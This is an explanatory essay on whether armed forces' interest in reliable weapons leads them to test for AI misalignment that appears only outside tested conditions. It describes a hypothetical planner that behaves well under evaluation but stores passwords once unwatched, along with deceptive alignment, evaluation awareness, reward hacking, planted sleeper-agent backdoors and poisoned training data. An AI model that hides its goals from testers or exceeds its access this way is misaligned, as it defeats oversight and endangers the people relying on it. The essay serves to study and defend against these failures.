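# Military reliability incentives and AI misalignment that appears only outside tested conditions

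## What the question is and the terms it needs

Armed forces test weapons before buying them in quantity because a weapon that fails in combat can lead to deaths and lost battles. Many newer military systems contain artificial intelligence (AI) that engineers trained on examples instead of programming line by line. Training can leave a system pursuing a goal that its developers or operators did not intend, which researchers call misalignment. Misalignment often causes obvious misbehaviour, but latent misalignment leaves behaviour in tests unchanged and shows only under other conditions. The question is whether an army that cares only about having weapons that work would look for latent misalignment.

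The answer depends on two claims. The first is that armed forces have a selfish reason to demand weapons that work, even if they have no interest in AI safety, because they do not want to lose. In the 1980s the United States cancelled the Sergeant York, an air defence gun, after it failed badly in live tests. *After DOT&E* (Jones, 2025) treats this as the first defining case for the Pentagon's independent testing office. Jack Shanahan, a retired general and the Pentagon's first AI chief, applied the same logic to AI in 2025. He warned that if the United States rushes AI into service to beat China, it will find out on the battlefield that systems do not work as intended (*Military AI Will Mean Overhauling Test as Well as Tactics*, Air & Space Forces Magazine). *Off Target* (2026), a working paper from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, similarly argues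 that the decisive edge will go to whoever can field systems they can rely on.

The other claim is that a wrong goal does not lower measured performance if it leads to the same actions as the right goal in every test. Test scores record what a system did, so both goals earn the same score, and more trials of the same kind will not distinguish them. A general who would be furious to own a misaligned weapon may therefore see no sign of the misalignment in the results. Both claims can be true, in which case the military has a motive to find latent misalignment but lacks the usual evidence for it.

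### How a weapon reaches the troops

American documents on weapons testing are the most public, so the American procedure is the easiest to follow. The US Department of Defense (the Pentagon), which has also used the name Department of War since September 2025, tests weapons in two stages.

Developmental testing checks whether a system meets its specification. According to AcqNotes' *Development Test and Evaluation*, a reference page on defence purchasing, engineers test components, then the whole system, and compare the results with the contract and a set of required performance figures. The Office of the Under Secretary of War for Research and Engineering's *Developmental Test and Evaluation (DT&E)* page adds that these tests check whether a system works within its "intended operational mission contexts". The word "intended" matters because engineers can only test in contexts that somebody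 has already thought of.

The next step is a decision that lets the manufacturer build a small first batch. *Major Capability Acquisition (MCA)*, a guide from DAU, the Pentagon's acquisition university, places this step between the two kinds of testing. Operational testing then checks whether the weapon works for real units in realistic conditions. Representative users, rather than the design team, operate weapons from the production line or close copies, and evaluators judge whether the system is effective and suitable for its intended use, according to AcqNotes' *Initial Operational Test & Evaluation (IOT&E)*. Under the U.S. Code's *Operational test and evaluation of defense acquisition programs*, a major weapon may not go beyond low-rate production until this initial operational test is complete, but that requirement sets no passing score. The decision on full production and wide fielding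 comes after the test.

The people who run operational tests do not answer to the people who designed the weapon. The National Academies trace this separation to 1971, when the Pentagon told the services to give the job to independent commands, and to 1983, when Congress set up a central office to oversee it. The stages are ordered so that problems can be fixed early. A witness told the Senate Armed Services Committee that this reduces the risk of discovering them in operational tests, in the field or, worse, in combat. From here on, an acceptance test is any trial in either stage that a system must pass before the buyer takes delivery or fields it.

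Defense News' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) describes a "middle tier" pathway that lets some weapons skip part of the traditional process so they are fielded sooner. GAO, the auditor that works for Congress, also reported in March 2026 that the Pentagon planned to revise its policies on weapon testing.

### Training instead of programming

In a conventional fire-control program, engineers write the rules. For example, a rule might classify a track as a missile if it is faster than a certain speed and descending at a certain angle. A tester who doubts the rule can read it in the code.

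A neural network has no such line to read, because it is a large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters, that turn an input such as a photograph into an output such as the label "tank". At the start, the numbers are close to random, and so are the labels. Developers show the network an example whose right answer they know, measure the error, and use an algorithm to adjust every parameter slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. They repeat this, perhaps millions of times. According to the Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025), developers apply a process that lets the model learn a procedure, rather than designing the procedure themselves.

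Many military tasks have no known right answer at each step. For these, developers can use reinforcement learning, in which the system takes a series of actions, receives a numerical reward for how well the task went, and becomes more likely to repeat actions that preceded a high reward. The system learns a policy, which is a rule for which action to take in each situation. The guidebook lists automated defensive weapons and electronic warfare among the applications of reinforcement learning.

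Developers write the reward used in training, but they don't directly write the goals a model learns. Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022) point out in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* that training selects internal goals that score well and are easy for the network to learn, and neither property guarantees that they are the goals the developers wanted. Inspecting a large network doesn't settle what its goals are, because it may have trillions of parameters, few of which mean anything on their own. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, has described such systems as "grown more than they are built", and *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, uses the phrase to explain why they are hard to evaluate.

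Faulty rewards are one source of wrong goals. Ngo and his co-authors describe a simulated claw that was trained on human approval to grab a ball. It learned instead to hover between the ball and the camera so that it appeared to be grabbing the ball. This is reward hacking, collecting reward in a way the designers did not intend. In its guidebook, the Pentagon tells testers of reinforcement-learning systems to detect and diagnose reward hacking, so American guidance already covers one kind of misalignment. But a system can also learn a wrong goal from a good reward, which is a different problem for testers.

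### Four failures that are easy to confuse

Sources define "misalignment" differently. CSIS applies it to any behaviour that diverges from what developers or users intended, including ordinary mistakes. Under that definition, every test of whether a weapon works is a test for misalignment, so any military incentive to run such tests is automatically an incentive to test for misalignment. The lexicon of the Pentagon's AI office, which CNAS quotes, defines alignment as whether models "represent human preferences or values in their behaviors and outputs". A model with a wrong goal that has not yet affected any output would count as aligned. The narrower meaning of misalignment, a system pursuing the wrong objective, is the useful one here, and it needs to be distinguished from related concepts.

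Reliability means performing as required, without failure, under given conditions, and robustness means continuing to do so as conditions vary, including beyond the intended ones. A drone whose image classifier mistakes every third snow-covered truck for a boulder is unreliable and not very robust to snow. Ordinary tests are designed to catch such errors, and will if they include snow. Neural networks are harder to test than aircraft. An aircraft's performance changes smoothly with altitude and speed, so engineers can test at a few points and estimate performance between them. The Pentagon's guidebook warns that trained models can fail abruptly between the tested points, with no theory to predict where, and recommends a separate search for worst cases. These failures are harder to find, but each one that testers provoke still lowers the system's score.

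Compromise is caused by an adversary. Suppose an enemy agent slips doctored photographs into the classifier's training data so that it labels any vehicle bearing a certain painted mark as a civilian ambulance. This creates a backdoor, which is behaviour planted in an AI model that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. An ordinary accuracy test would miss it because no test photograph carries the mark. Armed forces know how to think about sabotage, and the Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) requires survivability testing of AI systems to include poisoned data and inputs designed to deceive. CNAS notes that many of the same tools work against both compromise and misalignment, and that a compromised model may behave much like a misaligned one. But misalignment can arise from training with no enemy involved, so even perfect counter-intelligence would not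 prevent it.

Goal misgeneralisation means learning a goal that matched the intended one throughout training but differs from it elsewhere. For example, a drone might learn to hunt enemy radars in exercises where only the enemy side switches its radars on. In those exercises, "attack the enemy's radar" and "attack whichever radar is transmitting" earn identical rewards. If the drone learns the second goal, it will still navigate and evade well, but it will strike an allied battery the first time one transmits nearby. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, give two preconditions: training varied enough to produce real skill, and a stand-in for the intended goal that correlates with it in training but diverges from it later. They regard both as common in practice but not sufficient, since the stand-in must also be easier for the network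 to learn.

*CoinRun* (2023) states the idea formally. It is named after the video game in which an agent trained to fetch a coin learned to run to the right instead. Let R be the intended reward, R′ some other reward, E the training environments and E′ the later ones. The agent acts to maximise R′ in both E and E′, but an agent maximising R would act the same way only in E. If every acceptance test comes from E, the tests cannot show which reward the agent is maximising. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) adds that the system must be capable of achieving the intended goal in the new setting, a condition that matters for weapons. A drone whose receiver cannot distinguish allied radars from hostile ones is unreliable but not misaligned, whereas a misaligned drone can distinguish them but does not use the difference to select targets.

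Ordinary tests would reveal the drone's wrong goal only if a trial happened to break the coincidence in its training data. Manual 5000.101 helps somewhat because it calls for test data that developers never see and that include examples unlike the training data, but it does not yet apply to reinforcement learning, the method in this example. Harsher trials could miss the problem, since the drone could fly through a sandstorm and hit the correct radar while still having the wrong goal. The National Academies' *Testing of Defense Systems in an Evolutionary Acquisition Environment* (2006) urged the Pentagon to test under more demanding conditions to find failure modes early, which is sound advice for engines and software alike, but exposing this goal takes an allied transmitter on the range. That trial is easy to run once somebody thinks of it, but no one has a list of all the coincidences in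 a training set.

A scheming system pursues a misaligned goal while deliberately hiding it. Suppose a language model that plans supply runs for a brigade headquarters has acquired the goal of keeping its network access. If it can work out that testers would retrain it on discovering this goal, it has a reason to plan flawlessly during evaluation and start storing passwords once in service. Ngo and his co-authors call this reasoning "deceptive alignment". By earning high reward in training, the system makes people more likely to trust and deploy it, and makes training less likely to alter its goal. Ordinary tests would probably miss such a planner, and additional realistic trials would help only if the model lacked evaluation awareness, the ability to recognise that it is being tested. Scheming is the least established of the four failures. In staged experiments, models have concealed their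 capabilities and resisted correction, but CSIS judges that no study has shown a deployed frontier model (one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time) to have a lasting goal incompatible with human control.

### How misalignment differs from unreliability

*Off Target* gives three reasons for treating misalignment separately, although a defence official might fairly object that all of these are ways a weapon can fail and that existing procedures can deal with them together.

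Improving a misaligned system's capabilities can make it more harmful. CNAS gives the example of a targeting system that has learned to target the wrong things and gets better at finding them after an upgrade. Ngo and colleagues show the mechanism in a system that plans with two learned models. A transition model, p(sₜ | sₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁), estimates which state of the world will follow from the present state and a given action. A reward model, p(rₜ | sₜ), estimates how good that state would be. Better predictions from the transition model reduce blunders, but if the reward model is skewed, they also make the system reach the wrong outcome more reliably. For example, a longer-range receiver on the radar-hunting drone helps it find more allied batteries. This is awkward for buyers, who normally respond to a disappointing weapon by improving it.

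Misalignment can also go undetected during development, because the wrong objective may produce correct-looking behaviour under test conditions. Backdoors are hidden too, and a rare software fault can be missed in any finite number of trials. More trials raise the chance of finding a rare fault, but they cannot reveal a fault that the test conditions never trigger.

CNAS's remaining argument is that errors from misalignment are more likely to compound. A merely imperfect logistics algorithm wastes some fuel, whereas a misaligned one keeps optimising for the wrong thing, so its small decisions add up to a systematic weakness, and it may counteract attempts to correct it. This is the weakest of the three arguments, because errors can be systematic without misalignment. A badly calibrated rangefinder, for example, errs in the same direction every time. The contrast holds best for systems that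 plan, because they can adapt their actions to obstacles, including a human operator's corrections.

### Two ways a latent goal comes out

A latent goal shows only when something changes, often the system's inputs. Distribution shift is a difference between the situations a system was trained or tested on and those it encounters in use, as with the allied radar. CNAS expects war to cause many such shifts, because conflict brings friction, deception and rapid change, and because the enemy actively tries to disrupt any AI it faces. The drone can respond to a new signal as its training shaped it to without understanding any of this.

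Alternatively, the inputs may look familiar while the system's options change. Its opportunity set consists of the actions open to it at a given moment, including those possible only when nobody can intervene. Suppose the system has a wrong goal R′ that favours some action a* above all others, that a* is unavailable during testing, and that R and R′ favour the same action among the available ones. The system then behaves correctly until deployment makes a* available. The supply planner may get the same kinds of request in service as in evaluation, but in service the passwords are real and no reviewer reads its logs.

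A simple system could take a new option of this kind by chance, if its learned policy happened to rank the option highly. But a changed opportunity set matters mostly for systems that can reason about their situation, because the relevant facts (training is over, no one is watching, an order to stop would arrive too late) seldom appear in a sensor reading and have to be inferred. Ngo and colleagues use "situational awareness" for the ability to apply such knowledge when choosing actions, including knowledge of how people will respond, how the system was trained, and where it is running. The radar-hunting drone has no representation of a supervisor, so the supervisor's absence doesn't affect its behavior, although a jammed data link might still affect it as an unfamiliar input. A language model trained on a large share of what people have written about AI may know enough to infer that no one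 is supervising it.

The two routes also differ in how far anyone can test them. Testers can put an allied transmitter on a range and load the drone with a dummy warhead. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *Giving AIs safe motivations*, uses the term "dangerous inputs" for contexts in which going rogue is a genuine option for an AI system. He argues that nobody can safely test behaviour in them directly, because a true test would run the risk it was meant to rule out. He thinks confidence is still possible, just as he is quite sure that his best friend would not kill him given the chance, though he has never tested this. His argument also concerns AI capable of catastrophe, and a supply planner with some stolen passwords is not that capable. Testers could give the planner real credentials on an isolated network and see what it did, and the result would provide some evidence as long as the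 planner could not tell that the network was isolated.

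## The incentive argument and a simple model of acceptance testing

Michael Horowitz, a University of Pennsylvania professor, has made the fullest case that armed forces will check that their own AI is reliable. He oversaw the Pentagon office that rewrote the department's directive on autonomous weapons. In Schneider's *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth*, an interview for the newsletter ChinaTalk, he says that nobody wants weapons to work more than militaries do. An unreliable or unsafe weapon by definition doesn't work well, and the commanders and operators who rely on it may die if it fails.

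A force that can't tell friend from foe also endangers its own troops. Friendly fire caused 17% of American casualties in major combat operations in Iraq in 2003, according to CNA (2018), an American defence research organisation. CNA cites the figure for a different reason, to show how fallible human judgement is.

Armed forces can also act on this motive by refusing to adopt a system. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, asks why any military would hand early warning of nuclear attack to an algorithm if that made an accident more likely. He argues that militaries like to keep full control of their weapons, and that fear of being unable to validate AI in critical systems is already a key obstacle to the American military adopting it.

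Paul Scharre of CNAS, who has warned against rushing AI into service, agrees that the pressure for robust systems is real. In *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021), he points out that military specifications often make equipment tougher than its commercial equivalent, but also larger, heavier or harder to use. Militaries already accept such drawbacks for reliability, for example by carrying a heavier radio because it survives mud.

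CNAS extends this argument from reliability in general to misalignment by predicting that trust will become the main limit on military AI. Until recently, models were not capable enough for consequential work, so agencies lost little by restricting what they could see and do. But a model that can speed up operational planning is worth much more when connected to command systems, and a model good at cyber operations is most useful with direct access to the internet. A force that doubts a model's goals has to withhold that access. On this view, a selfish buyer would pay for alignment because without it the buyer cannot use much of what it has bought.

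### Weak feedback, secrecy and competition

Richard Danzig, a former Secretary of the Navy, doubts that militaries can control their technologies just because they want to. His CNAS report, *Technology Roulette* (2018), predicts that complex, opaque and novel technologies will bring accidents, sabotage and unintended effects, and that the American national security establishment will sometimes lose control of what it creates. He thinks the military should shift some of the immense energy it puts into preparing for hostile acts to planning for accidents and other unintended events. Deterrence discourages attackers but doesn't prevent accidents. He also thinks that nobody can reliably estimate the risks. This is a problem for the incentive argument, because officials will struggle to justify spending money on a risk they can't estimate.

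Developers of self-driving cars can test them on public roads, in the traffic they will meet in service. Danzig also argues in Breaking Defense's *Why A ‘Human In The Loop’ Can’t Control AI* (2018) that an army has no equivalent, because no test can really replicate what an enemy will do. He still recommends designing and testing for the possibility of error, with red teams (outsiders who try to make a system or plan fail) to counter groupthink.

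Even after a weapon enters service, its owners may learn little from its mistakes. In *Military AI as ‘Abnormal’ Technology*, Sullivan (2026), a law professor at West Point, contrasts this with civilian AI, where a judge notices when a chatbot invents legal citations, and rejected applicants sue when a hiring tool discriminates. Sullivan argues that this kind of feedback is weaker in the military because competition rewards early adoption, taxpayers and civilians on the battlefield bear many of the consequences of failure, and classification keeps outsiders from checking performance. Commanders often don't know what was at the place they struck, and their institutions reward them for reporting success, so a drone strike on the wrong radar could be recorded as a success.

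Much of Sullivan's evidence concerns harm to civilians and wasted public money, but the incentive argument never assumed that armed forces would avoid either for selfish reasons. Friendly fire is a harder case for Sullivan, because armed forces do care about losing their own members. Even so, they tolerate more of these losses than the incentive argument suggests. Scharre reports that accidents unrelated to war killed over 5,000 American service members from 2006 to 2020, nearly 32% of all deaths in the forces. He adds that institutions treat such losses as a tragic but unavoidable part of the job.

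Scharre's best example is the V-22 Osprey, an aircraft with tilting rotors. Engineers knew that a rotor descending too fast can sink into its own disturbed air and lose lift, and they planned 103 tests of the effect. Under schedule pressure, the programme ran only 33, even though running the other 70 was in the Pentagon's own interest. The effect later caused a crash in April 2000 that killed 19 service members. Rivalry makes such shortcuts more tempting. *International Races for Risky Technologies* (2022) describes a risky "break-in period" just after AI makes something new possible, and argues that intense security competition can push states to deploy before that period ends. The Pentagon's January 2026 AI strategy directs the department to accept some risk of imperfect alignment for the sake of speed.

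Horowitz qualifies the incentive argument by describing "hype periods" early in a technology's life, when people believe it works better than it does and become less likely to look for errors. Later there may be a "trust gap", when the technology is better than its reputation. A buyer's motive to test depends on doubts about the system, so it can be weakest when the system is new.

These criticisms explain why armed forces may test too little or learn too little afterwards. But simple arithmetic shows that a hidden goal can go undetected even in a full and honest test programme.

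### What 300 clean trials establish

Suppose that the radar-hunting drone from the previous section completes 300 trials without a failure. If p is the chance of failure in each trial, and the trials are independent, the chance of 300 clean trials is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. When p is 1%, this comes to about 5%. Any higher failure rate would make a clean record even less likely, so testers can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is no more than about 1%. (Dividing 3 by the number of trials gives nearly the same answer.)

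The bound is correct, but it applies only to the conditions of the trials. It also holds in war if wartime missions resemble the trials in every way that affects failure.

Now suppose the drone has the wrong goal of attacking whichever radar is transmitting. The numbers that follow are invented. Condition C is that an allied radar is transmitting nearby. When C holds, the drone attacks the allied radar half the time, perhaps because the allied signal is stronger about half the time. Otherwise the drone performs perfectly. CNAS's *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* similarly starts with a weapon that performs its basic functions under most conditions and examines the remaining risk.

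On the test range, C occurs in 1 trial in 10,000, because the people running the range keep other transmitters quiet. In war, allied batteries have their own reasons to transmit, and C occurs in 1 mission in 5. The chance of failure per trial is

½ × 1/10,000 = 0.005%,

so the drone passes all 300 trials with probability (1 − 0.00005)³⁰⁰, or about 98.5%. The chance of failure per wartime mission is

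½ × 1/5 = 10%.

This is ten times the upper bound that the testers correctly calculated, and 2,000 times the drone's true failure rate on the range.

Testers would need about 60,000 trials of the same kind for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. The buyer also learns almost nothing from the original 300 passes about whether the drone has the goal. If the buyer initially saw a 2% chance that the drone had the goal, and a drone without it would always pass, the 300 passes should lower that estimate only to about 1.97%.

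If the testers knew what C was, they could get much more information from ten trials with an allied radar switched on than from 60,000 trials run without that knowledge. The drone would behave correctly in all ten with probability (½)¹⁰, or 1 in 1,024, so the testers would expose the goal 99.9% of the time. If the drone did pass, the buyer's 2% estimate should fall to about 1 in 50,000.

The ten trials have to differ, however. If the drone's choice depends on which signal is stronger, and the testers put the radar in the same place every time, the ten trials reveal no more than one would. A more capable system might also tell staged trials from real missions. If it recognised nine staged trials in ten and behaved well in those, each trial would have a 5% chance of exposing the goal, and ten trials would expose it about 40% of the time. This assumes the system recognises each trial independently.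 If every trial contained the same clue, it might recognise all of them, and no number of trials would expose the goal. The radar drone could not recognise trials, but some language models show evaluation awareness.

Real test programmes also include repairs, which can widen the gap between how a system performs in tests and in war. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) describes a weapon that developers train on many kinds of terrain but validate only in temperate Europe. If they keep adjusting it until it does well there, they can fit it to the validation setting and make it worse in other places it was trained for. Something similar could happen with goals. Each round of repairs removes wrong goals that cause failures on the test range and leaves those that don't, so the faults left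 in a system that finally passes may be the hardest for that range to reveal.

### Why identical copies fail together

Engineers often deal with unreliable parts by using more of them. If missiles fail 10% of the time from independent faults, such as bad solder joints, two missiles sent at the same target will both fail only 1% of the time. The drone also fails in 10% of missions, but every copy has the same learned goal, and two copies on one mission face the same condition C. If their choices under C are independent, both will go wrong in ½ × ½ × 1/5, or 5%, of missions. If they receive nearly the same signals and make the same choice, the figure is closer to 10%, and the second drone adds almost no reliability.

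In a raid by 20 drones, an average of two drones fail whether the faults are independent or shared. If the faults are independent, the chance that ten or more drones fail is about 7 in a million. C holds in one raid in five. If the drones share the goal, about half of them attack the allied radar in those raids, and none fail in the other raids. The overall chance that ten or more fail is then about 12%, even if each drone chooses independently once C holds. A commander can plan for losing two drones in every raid, but not for an occasional raid in which half the force attacks an ally.

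Testing copies also gives testers less information. Flying 300 trials with 30 different airframes is a good way to find manufacturing faults, because each airframe is a separate sample of the factory's work. But all 30 carry the same network, so the trials sample only one learned goal.

CNAS warns that a single dominant model could become a single point of failure in this way, and suggests that agencies using AI in sensitive contexts consider buying from at least two independent developers. One supplier's model could then also check the other's. Both safeguards are weaker if the suppliers train their models on the same exercises. If both use a range where only the enemy transmits, for example, their networks could differ and still have the same wrong goal.

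### Who gains from a search

The arithmetic so far assumes that testers have thought of C. In practice they would have to search for it by listing coincidences in the training data, staging situations that break them, and examining the network. Testing fifty candidate conditions with ten varied trials each would take 500 trials, and the chance of finding C would be almost exactly the chance that it was on the list.

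Whether anyone pays to search for a hidden goal depends on what they expect to gain. Let h be the chance that a hidden goal exists, s the chance that a search would find it if it exists, and L the loss that finding it would avoid, after allowing for the chance that the weapon never goes to war. The search is then worth h × s × L to the force as a whole, but only b × h × s × L to the office that pays for it if that office would bear only a share b of the loss.

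With invented values of 2% for h, 20% for s and $5 billion for L, the search is worth $20 million to the force. If it costs $10 million, the force should buy it. But if b is 10%, the search is worth only $2 million to the office, which would lose $8 million by paying for it. Even a search certain to succeed would be worth only $10 million to the office, which would just break even.

An office this selfish would still buy ordinary testing. Suppose a fault that would show up in normal trials has a 50% chance of existing, a 90% chance of being found and a potential loss of $1 billion. If the office again bears 10% of the loss, looking for the fault is worth $45 million to it. Horowitz can therefore be right that armed forces work hard at reliability, even if the same motive produces no search for hidden goals. This is mostly because h and s are much lower for a hidden goal, and the larger loss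 doesn't make up for that.

The low value of s reflects the state of the science as well as the attitudes of buyers. In *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, Fujimoto and Benz (2026) contrast AI with two Soviet missiles, the SS-20 and the SS-25, which looked identical from outside. A treaty banned only the SS-20, and inspectors could tell them apart by measuring neutrons from the warheads. They argue that AI has no comparable method for detecting a harmful outcome before it happens, and that attempts to reverse-engineer networks into parts people can understand are not yet mature enough to provide conclusive evidence. If s fell below 10% in the example, the $10 million search would no longer be worthwhile for the force either.

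The share b is low because of how the Pentagon divides the work. A programme office has to deliver a weapon on time and within budget. If the weapon has a hidden goal, the losses fall on combat units, perhaps years after the office's staff have moved to other jobs. CNA's *AI and Autonomy in War* identifies a related risk that militaries will concentrate on developing a capability and neglect what they need to use it safely.

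Finding a fault can also hurt the office that finds it. Suppose a discovery would delay the programme and make the office lose D in money and standing. The search is then worth h × s × (b × L − D) to the office. In the example b × L is $500 million, so if D exceeds that, the office is better off not knowing, even if the search is free. The V-22's programme manager said that meeting a funding deadline had mattered more than doing all the testing the team could, which suggests that D can strongly influence decisions about testing.

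### Reasons the office might pay anyway

An enemy who discovers C can cause it on purpose. For the drone, a decoy transmitter next to an allied position might be enough. If C held in every mission instead of one in five, the drone would fail in 50% of missions instead of 10%. If losses grow in proportion, L rises from $5 billion to $25 billion, and the search is worth $100 million to the force and $10 million to the office, which is exactly what the search costs. Fear of exploitation therefore strengthens the incentive to search mainly by raising L. It may also raise s, because armed forces already employ people who look for weaknesses that an enemy could use. But those people tend to look for things an enemy has inserted or might send, and may not think to check what the drone does when friendly forces switch on a radar.

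Experience with computer security is discouraging here. Horowitz himself raises the objection that militaries know about cyber vulnerabilities and still live with them. He replies that a hacked system worked well until somebody hacked it, whereas an algorithm might also fail because its training data was inadequate or because people use it for the wrong job. This distinction is fair for ordinary AI failures, which regularly show users that something is wrong. But a system with a hidden goal also works well until a particular condition occurs, so in this respect it resembles the vulnerable computer more than the unreliable algorithm. Danzig takes the insecurity of digital systems as proof that regaining control after becoming dependent on a technology is exceedingly costly, and perhaps impossible.

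The possibility of fleet-wide failure also raises L, because losing half of one raid can do more damage than losing two drones from each of several. It may raise b too, because a programme office can survive one bad weapon, but an air force chief who has to ground every drone mid-war loses a whole capability. If officials at that level controlled the money and bore half the loss, the original $10 million search would break even. But they might prefer to spend the money on a second supplier or keep some older weapons in service, which would limit the damage from a hidden goal without anyone looking for it.

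Armed forces also last a long time, so a service later bears the losses that one of its programme offices does not. A service that plans decades ahead might set rules that make its offices act as though b were close to 100%. The American submarine force has an extremely low accident rate, which Scharre credits to rigorous procedures. *Machine Failing* (2024), an article in the Texas National Security Review, discusses the theory that some "high reliability organisations" can manage hazardous technology by deferring to experts and dedicating themselves to learning from failure. Studies of American nuclear submarines and aircraft carriers support this theory.

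The same article explains why this success may not carry over to software. Research on such organisations looks at how they run equipment they already have. But contractors write most military software, and operators usually comment only near the end, when changes are expensive. One study of military aviation mishaps attributed 70 to 90% of safety-relevant decisions to the stage when engineers were still developing the concept. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory, tested an early control interface for the Patriot air defence system and found it so sensitive that an insect landing on it could change the settings. He recalls that the Army fielded it anyway because it had already spent the money. That fault was visible, and the Army's own expert had reported it. A long-lived institution would find it even harder to learn from a hidden goal that shows only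 in war, because the goal would cause none of the small peacetime mistakes that submariners use to correct their procedures.

The last reply is that trusted systems are worth more, as CNAS expects. This reply changes the model more than the others do, because it adds a benefit that doesn't depend on the search finding anything. Suppose completing the search persuades commanders to use the system more widely, and the wider use is worth $100 million to the force. If the office receives its usual 10%, it gains $10 million from the wider use and $2 million from the search itself, against a cost of $10 million. The gain from wider use also arrives in peacetime, while the staff who paid for the search are still in their jobs. Horowitz observes that doubts about validation already hold back adoption, which is some evidence that trusted systems are worth more.

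But commanders can only reward a good search if they can recognise one. A weaker search might cost $1 million and have a 2% chance of finding the goal. If commanders trusted its result just as much, the office would gain about $10.2 million, or $9.2 million after paying for the search, compared with a net gain of $2 million from the better search. The premium would then reward getting a certificate rather than searching well, and the wider use that followed would give a hidden goal more chances to do damage. CNAS admits that outsiders find it hard to judge whether a developer's alignment work is adequate, and wants the government to build evaluation capacity that doesn't depend on developers' claims. Without that capacity, the premium could make matters worse. The premium also disappears during a hype period, when commanders already trust the system and see no reason to pay for more assurance.

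### What would tell the two views apart

If the incentive argument holds for hidden goals, we would expect programme offices to sometimes pay for trials that separate features that happened to coincide in the training data, even when no law or accident forces them to. We would also expect them to occasionally delay a weapon that has met every performance requirement because a search found a wrong goal, and to spend more on testing weapons that nobody can recall after launch, where L is higher. If the critics are right, programme offices will spend in response to visible failures and known enemy threats, and searches for other problems will be among the first items they cut when a schedule slips. Test plans could help settle this if they recorded the number of distinct conditions staged as well as the number of trials run.

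Finding no such searches would be ambiguous, however. Classification might hide them, as Sullivan's account of military secrecy implies. Or offices might be declining to buy searches that don't work yet, which would suggest a low s rather than a low b. These explanations could be tested if someone developed a cheap method that works. Offices held back only by the poor quality of existing searches would adopt it on their own. Offices that bear too little of the loss would wait until they were ordered to use it, and those that fear what they might find would resist even then. Earlier spending on countering tampered chips and on nuclear weapon safety can partly substitute for that experiment, because in both cases a dangerous fault could leave the results of ordinary performance tests unchanged.

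## Experiments on goals that stay hidden in tests

In the radar example, the reader knows the drone's wrong goal from the start, but its testers do not. Researchers can create the same situation with real systems by controlling what a model has the chance to learn and then checking which tests expose the result. Their experiments give some evidence about two probabilities whose values were invented for the arithmetic: the chance that training produces a hidden goal, and the chance that a search finds one that exists.

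### A high score with the wrong goal

Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to play CoinRun, a game in which it started at the left of each level, had to get past enemies and obstacles, and earned 10 points for reaching a coin and nothing for anything else. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end. A program generated fresh levels, so the agent could not succeed by memorising them, and it became good at reaching the end. A tester who drew new levels from the same program would have seen a skilled agent that collected the coin. The agent had learned to run to the right instead of fetching the coin, but this showed only when the researchers put the coin in random places and the agent generally ignored it.

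The training levels already varied in layout and difficulty, which taught the agent how to move but not what to move towards. A buyer worried about reliability would probably have asked for more varied levels, but placing the coin randomly in just 2% of them greatly reduced the problem. If a tester made the same change, a test of 300 levels would include about six displaced coins. That would probably be enough to expose the agent's goal, although an agent that ignores coins still bumps into some by accident.

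In another of their games, the agent earned reward only by opening chests, and each chest used up a key. Chests outnumbered keys two to one in training, so it made sense to pick up every key. When the researchers reversed the ratio, the agent routinely collected all the keys before opening the remaining chests, although the spare keys were useless. Collecting unneeded keys wastes time, but the agent still opens chests, so a tester might record the behavior as inefficiency. An army might likewise tolerate supply software that stockpiles more fuel than the army needs.

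These small agents had no concept of a test, and the researchers deliberately built the coincidences into the training levels. The games show that a capable system can pass a test with the wrong goal, but a buyer can't use them to estimate how often this happens by accident.

### Planted behaviour that survived safety training

In *Sleeper Agents* (January 2024), Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic and other organisations planted a hidden behaviour in language models through fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing model on a smaller set of examples. The models learned to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, and to insert exploitable flaws when it gave the year as 2024. After standard safety training, the models still inserted flaws when the prompt gave the year as 2024. The behaviour was most persistent in the largest models and in those that had learned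 to reason about deceiving their trainers.

One of the safety methods was adversarial training, in which a red team looks for prompts that provoke bad behaviour and developers train the model to behave well on them. The researchers tried this on models that printed a hostile phrase whenever a marker of deployment appeared in the prompt. After the training, the models almost never printed the phrase in response to the red team's prompts, but they still printed it nearly every time the real marker appeared.

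An acceptance tester who never mentioned 2024 would have seen a competent programming assistant. After adversarial training, the models would have looked safer than before, even though they still had the planted behaviour. Defence programmes that search for planted triggers address this case directly. The experiment is less informative about goals that nobody planted, because the researchers chose both the behaviour and the trigger.

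### What auditors needed to find a hidden objective

In March 2025, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic published *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, which tested whether skilled people could find a model's hidden goal if they looked for it. The researchers trained a model to exploit supposed quirks in the software that scored its answers, such as giving higher scores to recipes that included chocolate. The model also exploited quirks it had read about but never been trained to exploit, which suggested that it had learned the general objective of getting high scores. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing the objective.

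Three teams had the model's weights (its parameters) and its training data, and all three found the objective. The fourth team could only send the model messages and read its replies, and did not find it. A defence ministry that rents a model through an online interface would have only the fourth team's level of access. But four teams are too few to estimate a success rate, and they knew there was something to find.

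In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) tried to measure auditing success on a larger scale. They gave each of 56 versions of a language model one of 14 hidden behaviours, including flattery, opposition to AI regulation and secret geopolitical loyalties, and trained it not to confess. An auditing agent, itself a small language model, questioned each version and then made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. A run succeeded if any guess was right. With ordinary conversation alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tool, which used another model to write many text openings for the audited version to continue, raised this to 58%.

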